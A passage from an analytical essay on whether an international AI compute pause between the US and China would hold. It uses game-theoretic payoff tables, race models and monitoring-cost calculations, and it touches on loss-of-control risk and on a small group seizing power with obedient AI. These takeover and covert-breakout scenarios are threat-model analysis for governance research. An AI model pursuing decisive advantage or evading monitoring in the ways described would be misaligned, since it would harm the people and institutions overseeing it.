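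This result assumes that the two sides neither trade nor copy each other's technology. With trade, everyone outside a country can combine against it, so it needs more than half of the world's output to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter. It could pass half if AI enlarged its share as much as industrialisation enlarged Britain's, and together with its allies it already produces more than half. Copying is the harder obstacle, because American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and foreign firms would learn from them. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

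An AI lead may become lasting dominance even without recursive self-improvement. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models two economies whose gaps in technology, use of AI and hardware affect one another. In some simulations the follower catches up, but in others even a modest lead grows into extreme economic dominance, either because AI accelerates its own development or because wide use produces data and profits for further investment. The follower can do much more to prevent this while the gap is small, and leads that come from AI improving itself are generally hard to reverse once established. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that its owners can control it. It shows what could happen under those conditions but does not estimate how likely they are.

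Fearon argues that economic superiority no longer lets a country conquer a nuclear power. By Winter-Levy's figure, the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they still cannot make its government give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, where strength mattered more, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, where the side willing to accept more risk can win even if it is weaker.

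But North Korea's position would not reassure China. Delaney counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party loses power or the country stops being a great power. Nuclear weapons might prevent the first outcome but not the second. A much richer rival could win over China's trading partners and prevail in disputes that were not worth a nuclear war. It could also pay for the sensors and interceptors that are too expensive today. Growth may therefore threaten deterrence in the long run even if it gives the leading country no power to invade.

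### What leaders believe

Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. China has strong reasons to watch American AI closely, and a takeoff lasting months or years would give it time to notice. It might also fear that the United States would lose control of its AI, which could disempower both countries. But he notes that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence at all. His estimate is about what China would believe, and he lists nuclear deterrence among the reasons that belief might be wrong.

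Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that whether a country attacks depends more on what its leaders expect AI to do than on what it can actually do. If they think a rival is about to gain unstoppable weapons, a perfect defence or explosive growth, they may attack first, even if the rival would never have succeeded. The same reasoning applies to a compute agreement. A government may break it because it wrongly expects to gain lasting dominance, or break it before its rival does because it wrongly expects the rival to gain that dominance otherwise.

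Official language could encourage such mistakes. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and describes the administration as preparing the ground for "American AI dominance". The phrase refers to economic competition, but a Chinese official could easily take it to mean more than that.

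Beliefs can also support restraint. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country has less reason to attack early if it thinks it has time to respond to a rival's advance. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States lead, then copy its work and put the technology to better use. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that governments know too little about their own prospects, or their rivals' secrets, to be confident of victory. This uncertainty favours cooperation. It could disappear if one side pulled clearly ahead, and the side that thought it was losing might then take extreme measures.

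Leaders who trust their own second strike have less to fear, and Horowitz (2026) expects their states to be less likely to use AI in ways that could let a crisis escalate at machine speed. But some steps that protect a deterrent create other dangers. Winter-Levy mentions giving lower-ranking officers the authority to launch, which makes retaliation harder for an attacker to prevent but also makes an accidental launch more likely.

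### What permanent dominance would require

A temporary advantage becomes permanent only if the leader uses it before others catch up. If a country reaches superintelligence six months before its rival and the lag stays the same, it has six months to use its better AI to gain an advantage that the rival's own superintelligence could not undo. New missile defences now take years to build, and in the growth example the larger bloc needs 15 years to go from 60% to 86% of output. AI could speed up both, but armed forces would still have to test new systems and learn to use them. A short lead is therefore more likely to be decisive if the leader can slow its rival's AI work, or if its advantage depends on software rather than new factories.

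The leading country must also be willing to use its advantage. Winter-Levy attributes American restraint during the early nuclear monopoly partly to moral and political limits on what the country's leaders would do. He also points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States lost despite having far superior technology.

Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a country would almost certainly win, from an overwhelming one, with which it would win while losing almost nothing. A country with only a decisive advantage might leave its rival alone. Disempowering China, for example, would divert resources from a fast-growing American economy, end profitable trade and perhaps put some American cities at risk.

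The leader would also have to stop every serious rival from building comparable AI for as long as it wanted to stay dominant, through changes of government and against people with strong reasons to resist. Forethought thinks that many Americans would object to making other democracies poorer for this purpose, and that a small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might be more willing to do it. It also describes how a country that was already dominant could secure its position without constant coercion by claiming most of the resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

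A rival cannot safely rely on the leader's restraint. The United States could promise not to overthrow the Chinese government, but once it no longer feared retaliation, nobody could hold it to the promise. Delaney suggests that the United States could build the commitment into its AI systems, so that they would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a replacement without the same rule. He thinks it might be reluctant to constrain itself that much.

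## When breaking an agreement pays

Before breaking a compute agreement, even a government that believes it could gain lasting dominance would compare that prize with the benefits of complying and the consequences of a failed attempt. It would also have to guess what its rival is doing, because complying is much less attractive when the other country is already racing.

### Four possible outcomes

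Each of two countries can comply or advance, so each has four possible payoffs. T, for temptation, is a country's payoff if it advances while its rival complies and does not react in time. C is its payoff if both comply, R if both advance, and S if it complies while its rival advances.

Gan calculates each country's payoff from the chance of catastrophe, the value the country places on survival and on strategic control, and the cost of developing AI or pausing. In the example, survival is worth 1 and full control adds 4. If both countries comply or both race, each expects half the control. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

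| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: this country advances, its rival complies | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C: both comply | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| R: both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: this country complies, its rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Gan says there is no evidence for choosing the values assigned to survival and control, so the numbers illustrate the reasoning and are not predictions of what any government would do.

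Because T > C > R > S, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Advancing gives a country 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival complies, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances. Each country therefore does better by advancing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they would get if both complied.

If C is greater than T, and R is still greater than S, the two countries are in a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each country wants to comply if it expects the other to comply, and to race if it expects the other to race. Mutual compliance and mutual racing are both stable, though both countries prefer mutual compliance.

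An agreement can also fail simply because one government prefers R to C, as it may if it expects great benefits from AI and little danger. That government would refuse the agreement even if it trusted its rival completely.

### Why a decisive breakout weakens the threat of retaliation

Countries in a prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate if they face the same choice again and again. Suppose each complies every year until the other cheats, and then races for ever. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a government values a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. Complying for ever is worth C ÷ (1 − δ). Cheating brings T for one year and R in every later year, which is worth T + δR ÷ (1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if:

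δ ≥ (T − C) ÷ (T − R)

In Gan's example, the right side is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.32. A government would therefore prefer to comply if it valued next year's payoff at least about a third as much as this year's, and most governments are probably more patient than that. The condition is even easier to meet when cheating gains little, as with hiding a hundred warheads, because T is then barely above C.

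A breakout can remove the punishment. Suppose it has a chance π of winning permanently, in which case the cheater receives T every year. If it fails, the two countries race for ever as before. The condition becomes:

δ × (1 − π) ≥ (T − C) ÷ (T − R)

The threat of a future race now counts only in the cases where the breakout fails.

| Chance that a breakout wins permanently | Discount factor needed for compliance |
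|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32 |
| 25% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.80 |
| 65% | 0.91 |
| Above 68% | Impossible |

Since δ cannot exceed 1, once the chance of permanent victory is above about 68%, even a government that cares as much about the distant future as about the present would gain by breaking the agreement. This is the strongest version of the claim that AI makes agreements unstable.

The figure of 68% is only an illustration, because Gan's payoffs describe a single round that ends in a final outcome, while the calculation here treats them as if countries received them every year. In Gan's one-round game, the same ratio gives the minimum chance of catching a cheater in time. The threshold also depends on how much governments value control. If full control were worth 8 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 50%. If it were worth only 2, T would equal C and there would be no temptation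 to break the agreement. However valuable control is, the threshold stays above 30% in this example, because a country that complies already expects half of the control and a lone breakout has twice the risk of catastrophe.

The two countries may also have different thresholds for breaking the agreement. Suppose both know that the stronger one would win 60% of the control in an open race and would have the same share under the agreement. A perfectly patient stronger country would comply unless a breakout had more than an 83% chance of permanent success. The threshold for the weaker country, which gets less from complying, is 57%. The agreement holds only if both comply, so one that favours the stronger country may fail because the weaker country breaks it.

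A known end date weakens the threat further. In the last year of a pause, neither country can lose the other's future compliance by cheating, so each has a reason to cheat. If both expect this, they also have a reason to cheat the year before, and so on back to the start. Plan A's pause would end in 2040, so the countries would need to agree well in advance on what follows, and each would need to value that arrangement enough not to risk it by cheating.

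### If the winner might lose control

In these calculations, a lone breakout has a 20% chance of catastrophe. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a higher risk of losing control of it. Losing control of a system that could overpower a superpower's armed forces would be exceptionally dangerous. Such a system would also be harder to control, because it would probably have to improve very quickly to outmatch every rival's forces and AI systems, and methods that controlled earlier versions might fail before researchers could replace them. Racing would make this worse by drawing people and resources away from safety.

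Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption used to justify racing makes a loss of control both more likely and more damaging, though they don't estimate how likely it is. They add that a rival might attack before the project was finished, and that the few people in charge of a successful system would have an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. These risks lower the value of a breakout to the country as a whole, but a leader who expected to be one of those few people might see that advantage as a benefit.

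The effect on T is easy to calculate in Gan's example. If p is the chance that a lone breakout ends in catastrophe, then:

T = 5 × (1 − p) − 0.8

Each extra percentage point of risk (p) lowers T, the payoff from cheating while the rival complies, by 0.05. When p reaches 34%, T falls to 2.5, the payoff from mutual compliance. Above 34%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, and a country that is sure its rival will comply has no reason to cheat.

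| Perceived chance that a lone breakout ends in catastrophe | T | Chance of permanent victory above which even a perfectly patient government cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.95 | 51% |
| 20% | 3.20 | 68% |
| 30% | 2.70 | 88% |
| 34% | 2.50 | None |
| 40% | 2.20 | None |

The break-even probability depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a victory is. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a general formula:

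break-even probability = W ÷ (W + D)

W is how much better a successful breakout is than mutual restraint, and D is how much worse a catastrophe is. In Gan's example, W is 1.7 and D is 3.3, so a catastrophe is about twice as bad as a victory is good. If it were nine times as bad, the break-even probability would be 10%, and if it were 99 times as bad, 1%. The essay calls nine times a conservative assumption, since a catastrophe could mean human extinction. It notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run companies building advanced AI, have put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more.

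The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of a Chinese victory gives the United States no extra reason to break an agreement that China is keeping. That fear does give the United States more reason to race if it thinks China will break the agreement. A reader of the essay suggested that a leader might also personally gain something enormous from superintelligence, such as a much longer life. W could then be far larger for the leader than for the country.

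### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* applies similar reasoning to two countries that may differ in capability. Each can pause, which makes its AI completely safe, or race, which speeds up its progress but creates a 15% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it reaches superintelligence first. A country that pauses can still get there first, but is less likely to if its rival races.

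A safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is now the size of the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. A catastrophe costs both countries H. If both choose the same policy, the more capable country wins with probability:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Δ is one side's lead in capability, and σ is uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, a side with even a slight lead is almost certain to win the race.

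Suppose two countries are equally capable, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one secretly races, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but it also has a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is then 0.69 − 0.12H, which is less than 0.5 when H exceeds about 1.6, so above that level a mutual pause is stable. Mutual racing is also stable until H reaches about 8.9. Beyond that, each country would rather pause even if its rival races.

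| Equally capable countries | Mutual pause becomes stable at | Pausing becomes best whatever the rival does at |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | H = 1.6 | H = 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | H = 0.8 | H = 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | H = 0.8 | H = 2.2 |

These thresholds apply to equal countries, and they are not very high if a catastrophe means extinction. If one country has a large enough lead to win 88% of the time when both pause, it prefers to pause even against a racing rival once H exceeds 1.4. The country behind still prefers to race against a paused leader until H reaches 3.6, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Between those values, the leader pauses and the country behind races, which is what critics of unilateral restraint fear. This happens even though both countries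 assess the danger in the same way.

The 15% risk comes from surveys of AI researchers and is uncertain. The model also has only one round, and the race ends when one country wins. Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, reach similar conclusions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

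Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including the people who built it. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they write that if a country seriously understood this, "there would be no incentive for them to rush ahead". In Gan's example, a government certain of catastrophe would value a breakout at −0.8, which is worse than any other outcome in the table.

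Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion follows if governments share their near-certainty of disaster. The two accept that a government might act differently if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, so they still want monitoring and enforcement, including military force as a last resort.

### How much trust a stag hunt requires

A high perceived risk removes the temptation to cheat on a rival that complies, but a country can still race because it does not trust its rival. If q is the chance that the rival will comply, complying is the better choice when:

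q ≥ (R − S) ÷ [(R − S) + (C − T)]

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with a game in which a country gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, a country should comply if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will. They chose the numbers to show the structure of the game and did not derive them from estimates of the danger.

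In Gan's example, when the chance of catastrophe after a lone breakout is 35%, just above the break-even point, a country should comply only if it is at least 92% sure that its rival will too. At 40%, it still needs to be 67% sure. Governments rarely have that much confidence about an adversary's secret programmes, so an agreement may need good verification even when neither side wants to cheat.

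Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which distrust leads to a race. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds, because it sees a 10% chance of disaster if it builds and a 20% chance if it waits. It would wait if it were confident that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%.

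Fear of catastrophe can also weaken the threat that deters governments from breaking an agreement, although up to a point, a more dangerous race is a harsher punishment. If the risk of catastrophe in a two-sided race rises from 40% to 50% in Gan's example, and nothing else changes, R falls from 1.0 to 0.7. A perfectly patient government then complies unless a breakout has more than a 72% chance of permanent success, up from 68%.

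But if the risk in a two-sided race rises above 53%, R falls below S. A country that discovered a breach would then rather let the cheater win than resume its own project and make a catastrophe more likely. A cheater that knows this has little reason to fear being caught. Gan finds the same problem using the risks from the takeoff scenario used to calibrate the wider model, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race less dangerous.

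The argument that fear of losing control of AI will deter governments from breaking an agreement is strongest when they think a breakout is dangerous even if nobody else is racing. If they think the danger comes mainly from two countries racing each other, secretly breaking the agreement may look like the safer way to win.

### When leaders disagree about the danger

Most of these models assume that both governments see the same risks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. The least cautious of them may then decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

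Suppose the true risk from a breakout is 40%, above the break-even point of 34%, and two governments each make an honest estimate of it with a typical error of ten percentage points. Each then has about a 27% chance of estimating the risk below 34% and being tempted to cheat. If their errors are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one is tempted. Shared research and joint testing could reduce the errors, but could also lead both governments to make the same mistake.

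Governments may also trust their own safety work more than their rival's. Suppose each thinks its own breakout would have a 30% chance of catastrophe and its rival's would have a 40% chance. If both used the average, 35%, neither would want to cheat on a compliant rival. But at 30%, each values a successful breakout at 2.7 and compliance at 2.5, so both are tempted to cheat. Distrust of the other's safety work also gives each more reason to fear the other's project.

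A government with this view could break an agreement in the name of safety. According to Rendall and colleagues, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a lead before offering China a deal, and argued that the country could use part of that lead to work on alignment at the critical moment. This makes sense if the lead is secure and the leader does slow down. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack first, and that the American government might not use the time for safety. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

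Leaders may also accept a risk they fully understand. During the Cold War, some people said "better dead than Red", meaning that they would rather risk nuclear war than lose to communism. Officials who thought this way about AI might accept a risk of extinction above 10% to avoid being second. In Gan's terms, they would value control, or denying it to their rival, so highly that the break-even probability would rise. If full control were worth 8 instead of 4, that probability would be 43%, even after accounting for the larger gain from compliance.

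*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the rising number of expert warnings, opinion polls and government safety institutes as signs that concern about losing control is growing. These are reasonable evidence about public debate, but weaker evidence about what the few people who would decide whether to break an agreement think. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that at least one of them is thinking mainly about T. They also note that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first, and that the United States has loosened its chip export controls, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. If both governments are less committed to racing than the other believes, better information could bring them closer to an agreement.

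### What rivals know about each other

Information can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can cut safety precautions to move faster. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI and avoids disaster with probability equal to its own s.

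If every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by enmity, which measures how much teams dislike a rival winning. With enmity at its maximum of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If the teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions.

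With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the overall chance of disaster is 42% if capabilities are public, 33% if each team knows only its own, and zero if neither team knows either capability. The chance is lower with private information than with public information because only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When neither capability is known, a team gains too little from a small cut in safety to justify the risk.

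This result assumes that the best-performing team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Country i beats country j with probability:

e^(m × kᵢ) ÷ [e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ)]

Here k is a country's capability minus its safety effort, and m is decisiveness, or how reliably the better performer wins. Races are usually more dangerous when m is higher. If m is zero, each country has an even chance of winning whatever it does, so neither has a reason to cut safety. If m is very large, the slightest advantage decides the race.

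In the main example, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6, mainly because countries that see they are far apart compete less. Luck matters less as m rises, and above 6 public information is more dangerous, mainly because countries that see they are close cut safety to get ahead. At m = 6, a country with an even chance of winning can raise that chance to about 65% by cutting its safety level by 0.1.

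Emery-Xu and colleagues give two historical examples. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller, and American spending on the bomb later rose to 0.4% of national output. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, hoping that the United States would give up. The United States, which could not see the true numbers, built faster, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Both examples fit the model, but they are only illustrations, and there were other causes. For example, the United States had entered the Second World War by 1942, which would have raised spending on the bomb anyway.

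Automated AI research could make a race more decisive, because a lead of a few weeks late in takeoff may mean a large difference in capability. In that case, inspections that showed two countries were almost level could make them race more recklessly if the agreement broke down. But none of these race models includes an agreement that the information helps to verify. While an agreement lasts, the same inspections can give each country the confidence it needs to comply. A country also has more reason to avoid a breakdown if it knows that a very dangerous race would follow.

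The countries can also change the payoffs directly. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the lagging country gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side does better by continuing, so no outside authority has to enforce the pact. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries.

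Sharing safety research could make compliance more attractive. Gan estimates that if the follower matched the leader's safety research during a three-year pause, the chance of catastrophe under the agreement would fall by about a third. In the example, this raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. A perfectly patient government would then comply unless a breakout had more than about a 73% chance of permanent success, compared with 68% without the shared research.

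## How long a country has to answer a secret advance

A country that discovers a breach of a compute agreement can restart its own AI research, but this helps only if the cheater has not yet gained an irreversible advantage. The time before that happens, the response window, determines how good the monitoring has to be. In Gan's model, which combines the response window with the cost of monitoring, an agreement can become unworkable even though the gap between the two countries' AI systems has not changed.

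### The agreement game

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, the two countries race. If it accepts, each country pays η × m, where η is the cost of one unit of monitoring. Each then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause its capability research or secretly continue.

If only one country continues, inspectors make findings at random times, at an average rate of m a month. When m is 0.05, the average wait is 20 months, but a finding could come in the first week or not for years. If one comes within the response window of w months, the country that complied can restart, and both get the race payoff, R. Otherwise, the cheater gets T and the other country gets S. If both comply, both get C. As in the earlier example, T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6.

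The chance that no finding comes within the window is e^(−mw). If its rival complies, a country that cheats can therefore expect:

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

A country that complies gets C. Both choices cost the same in monitoring, so that cost drops out, and complying is at least as good when:

e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R) ÷ (T − R)

Taking logarithms gives the condition for deterrence:

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)]

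Here ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

There is also a limit on what they will pay. A country signs only if C − ηm is at least R, which means:

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least ξ × η ÷ (C − R), which Gan calls the critical window. In the example, ξ is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. With η set at 27, neither country will pay for more than 0.0556 findings a month, and the critical window is 6.89 months.

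At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, so w is 12 and deterring cheating requires 0.0319 findings a month. That rate means an average wait of about 31 months for a finding and a 32% chance of catching a cheater within the 12 months. That chance is enough to deter cheating because, compared with complying, a cheater loses 1.5 if caught and gains only 0.7 if it succeeds.

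### Why the window shrinks

The pause freezes what each country's AI can do, but in the example both countries keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. If a secret project starts a year into the pause, the follower has four times the compute to close the same gap, which makes its own research twice as fast. The extra compute does not speed up copying the leader's methods, so the window shrinks more slowly than research accelerates. If the project starts two years into the pause, the follower's own research is four times as fast and the window is roughly half as long as at the start.

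| Months into the pause | Follower's window (months) | Findings needed a month | Cost of monitoring to each country | Gain from cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The response window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breach, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

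A fixed deadline for detection therefore stops working as the pause goes on. Finding a breach within ten months is soon enough at the start, but if the breach began a year later, the follower would catch up in 8.6 months. Any delay in restarting the leader's research shortens the window further. A one-month delay moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9.

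The leader could cheat too. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a breach by the leader. If growing compute shortens that time as well, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the agreement stops being workable at month 12.4.

### What moves the date

The cost of monitoring and the growth of compute matter most. Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the critical window to 3.45 months and keeps cooperation workable through month 31.8. From then on, the planned 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed. Doubling the cost lengthens the critical window to 13.8 months. The follower's window is never that long, so the agreement cannot start. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation is workable only through month 10.9.

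When Gan doubles the length of takeoff from 18 months to 36, the date moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. This counts against the claim that a faster takeoff in itself makes agreements unstable, but the result is partly due to the test keeping other things fixed. In both versions, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, and the payoffs are the same. A faster takeoff might also make a lead more valuable. If full control were worth 8 instead of 4, ξ would rise to 0.69 and the critical window to 8.9 months, and cooperation would be workable only until about month 11.

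An agreement can also last longer if it requires both countries to do the same safety research. If C is 2.6 instead of the 2.5 used in the earlier calculation, Gan's critical window shortens to 5.44 months and the date moves to month 25.5. The countries would still be better off even if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by up to 27%.

Greater fear of a catastrophe does not always help cooperation. If governments believed in the 80% risk from the scenario behind the model, the threat to restart would not be credible at first, and during that time no amount of monitoring would deter a breach. At the usual monitoring cost, cooperation would be workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that cooperation lasts only a few days.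 If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 5.3.

The assumed cost of monitoring looks high. Each country pays 0.86 at the start of the pause, more than the 0.8 that the example assumes for the whole cost of developing AI. Inspectors and sensors alone would presumably cost much less, and the agreement could then remain workable for the entire pause. But η doesn't account for the secrets that inspectors might learn, a risk that Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

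Monitoring may also get harder during the pause. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by a co-author of Plan A, points out that as the world builds more compute, inspectors have to account for a larger share of it to rule out a secret project of a given size. If a dangerous project needs 1% of the world's compute at the start, and the total grows fourfold a year, the same project needs only 0.06% two years later. Gan keeps η constant, so if monitoring becomes more expensive, cooperation ends sooner than the model predicts.

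### Rivals that are nearly equal

The main example is favourable to an agreement because the follower makes most of its progress by copying, which slows as the gap closes. Gan also tests followers that do more of their own research, with the lag still set at six months.

| Follower's own research compared with the leader's | Window at the start (months) | Window after a year (months) | Last workable month |
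|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 | 8.6 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 71%, no copying | 6.0 | 3.3 | Never |
| 100%, equal compute and no copying | 4.4 | 2.4 | Never |

Deterring a follower that has as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement with such a follower could start only if monitoring were much cheaper. At half the assumed cost, it could start because the follower's window of 4.4 months is longer than the critical window of 3.45 months.

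Parrack's estimate of Chinese compute implies that China's research moves at about a third of the American pace. An agreement between the two countries would then be workable for only about six months at the monitoring cost Gan assumes (interpolating between the table's rows). The example's figure of almost 19 months is probably too optimistic for the United States and China, unless monitoring is cheaper.

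If the two countries are equally capable when they pause, either one moves ahead as soon as it cheats. Gan therefore asks how large a lead a breakout needs to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of takeoff. If six months is enough, no agreement is workable. If it takes nine months, cooperation lasts until month 5.7, and if it takes 12, until month 12.4. If a breakout is decisive only when the secret project completes the whole 18-month takeoff, cooperation lasts until month 22.8. An agreement between equals therefore depends heavily on whether a lead of a few months brings dominance.

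The last workable date also depends on each side's prospects in a race. If the leader would win 55% of the control in a race and have the same share under the agreement, the follower has less to gain from complying, and the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it moves to month 2.9. If the leader would get 45%, cooperation lasts until month 25.7. An agreement that gave the follower somewhat more than it could expect from a race might therefore last longer, if the leader would accept it.

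### Whether freezing compute would stop the decline

In the model, the window shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If compute stopped growing when the pause began, a secret project in the third year would be no faster than one in the first week, and Gan's equations would give a window of about 15 months throughout the pause. This is longer than the original 12 months because the cheater also could not add chips during its secret advance.

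Compute would have to stop growing early in the pause. If it stopped after one year, the window would stay at about 10 months, but if it stopped after two, the window would be about 6.6 months, already below the critical level.

Better algorithms would still shorten the window. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists increasingly efficient compute among the broader challenges for verification, although it describes these as possibly manageable. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement, which would have a similar effect to tripling the number of chips every year. If a follower could use all of those gains, and the window again started at 12 months, cooperation would last until about month 23, only four months longer than with Gan's fourfold yearly growth in chips.

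Plan A lets compute grow and restricts which new algorithms developers may use. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder" and estimates that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He cites an estimate by Plan A's developers that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With the square-root rule that Gan uses, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Under either rule, a country would have much less time to answer a secret advance as compute grew.

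A cheater under Plan A could also start with better software. Companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and the countries in the deal decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could use all the banned ones at once.

Davidson leans towards stopping countries from building chip factories and data centres at first, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. The countries could add chips later if that proved safer, but persuading them to destroy chips they had already built would be much harder. He acknowledges that software would leak to covert projects more easily than hardware.

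One of the main reasons Plan A lets compute grow is that algorithms can leak, while inspectors can physically guard chips. Assuming half of AI progress comes from chips and half from algorithms and data, *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* roughly estimates that covert projects could use about 38% of that progress if developers published all their research, but only about 7% if the researchers and auditors who saw the algorithms worked in near-total isolation. That isolation would leave governments and the public with almost no information for making safety rules. More chips would also let developers choose safer methods that need more compute.

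The choice depends partly on which kind of cheating is more likely. Growth in compute helps a country that seizes its declared data centres, while better software helps a small project using hidden chips. A contributor to *Plan A*, the project's suggestions for further work, writes that a version of the plan that mainly limited compute would address Davidson's concern and be easier to enforce.

The review *plan a by ai 2040* doubts that a faster intelligence explosion would be much more dangerous, because researchers would know more about aligning AI by the time it began. Countries might also choose to go slower than their chips allowed. This is a reasonable objection to Davidson's claim about the risk of losing control, but a country would still have no more time to answer a rival that had decided to go as fast as it could.

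### Applying the model to Plan A's pause

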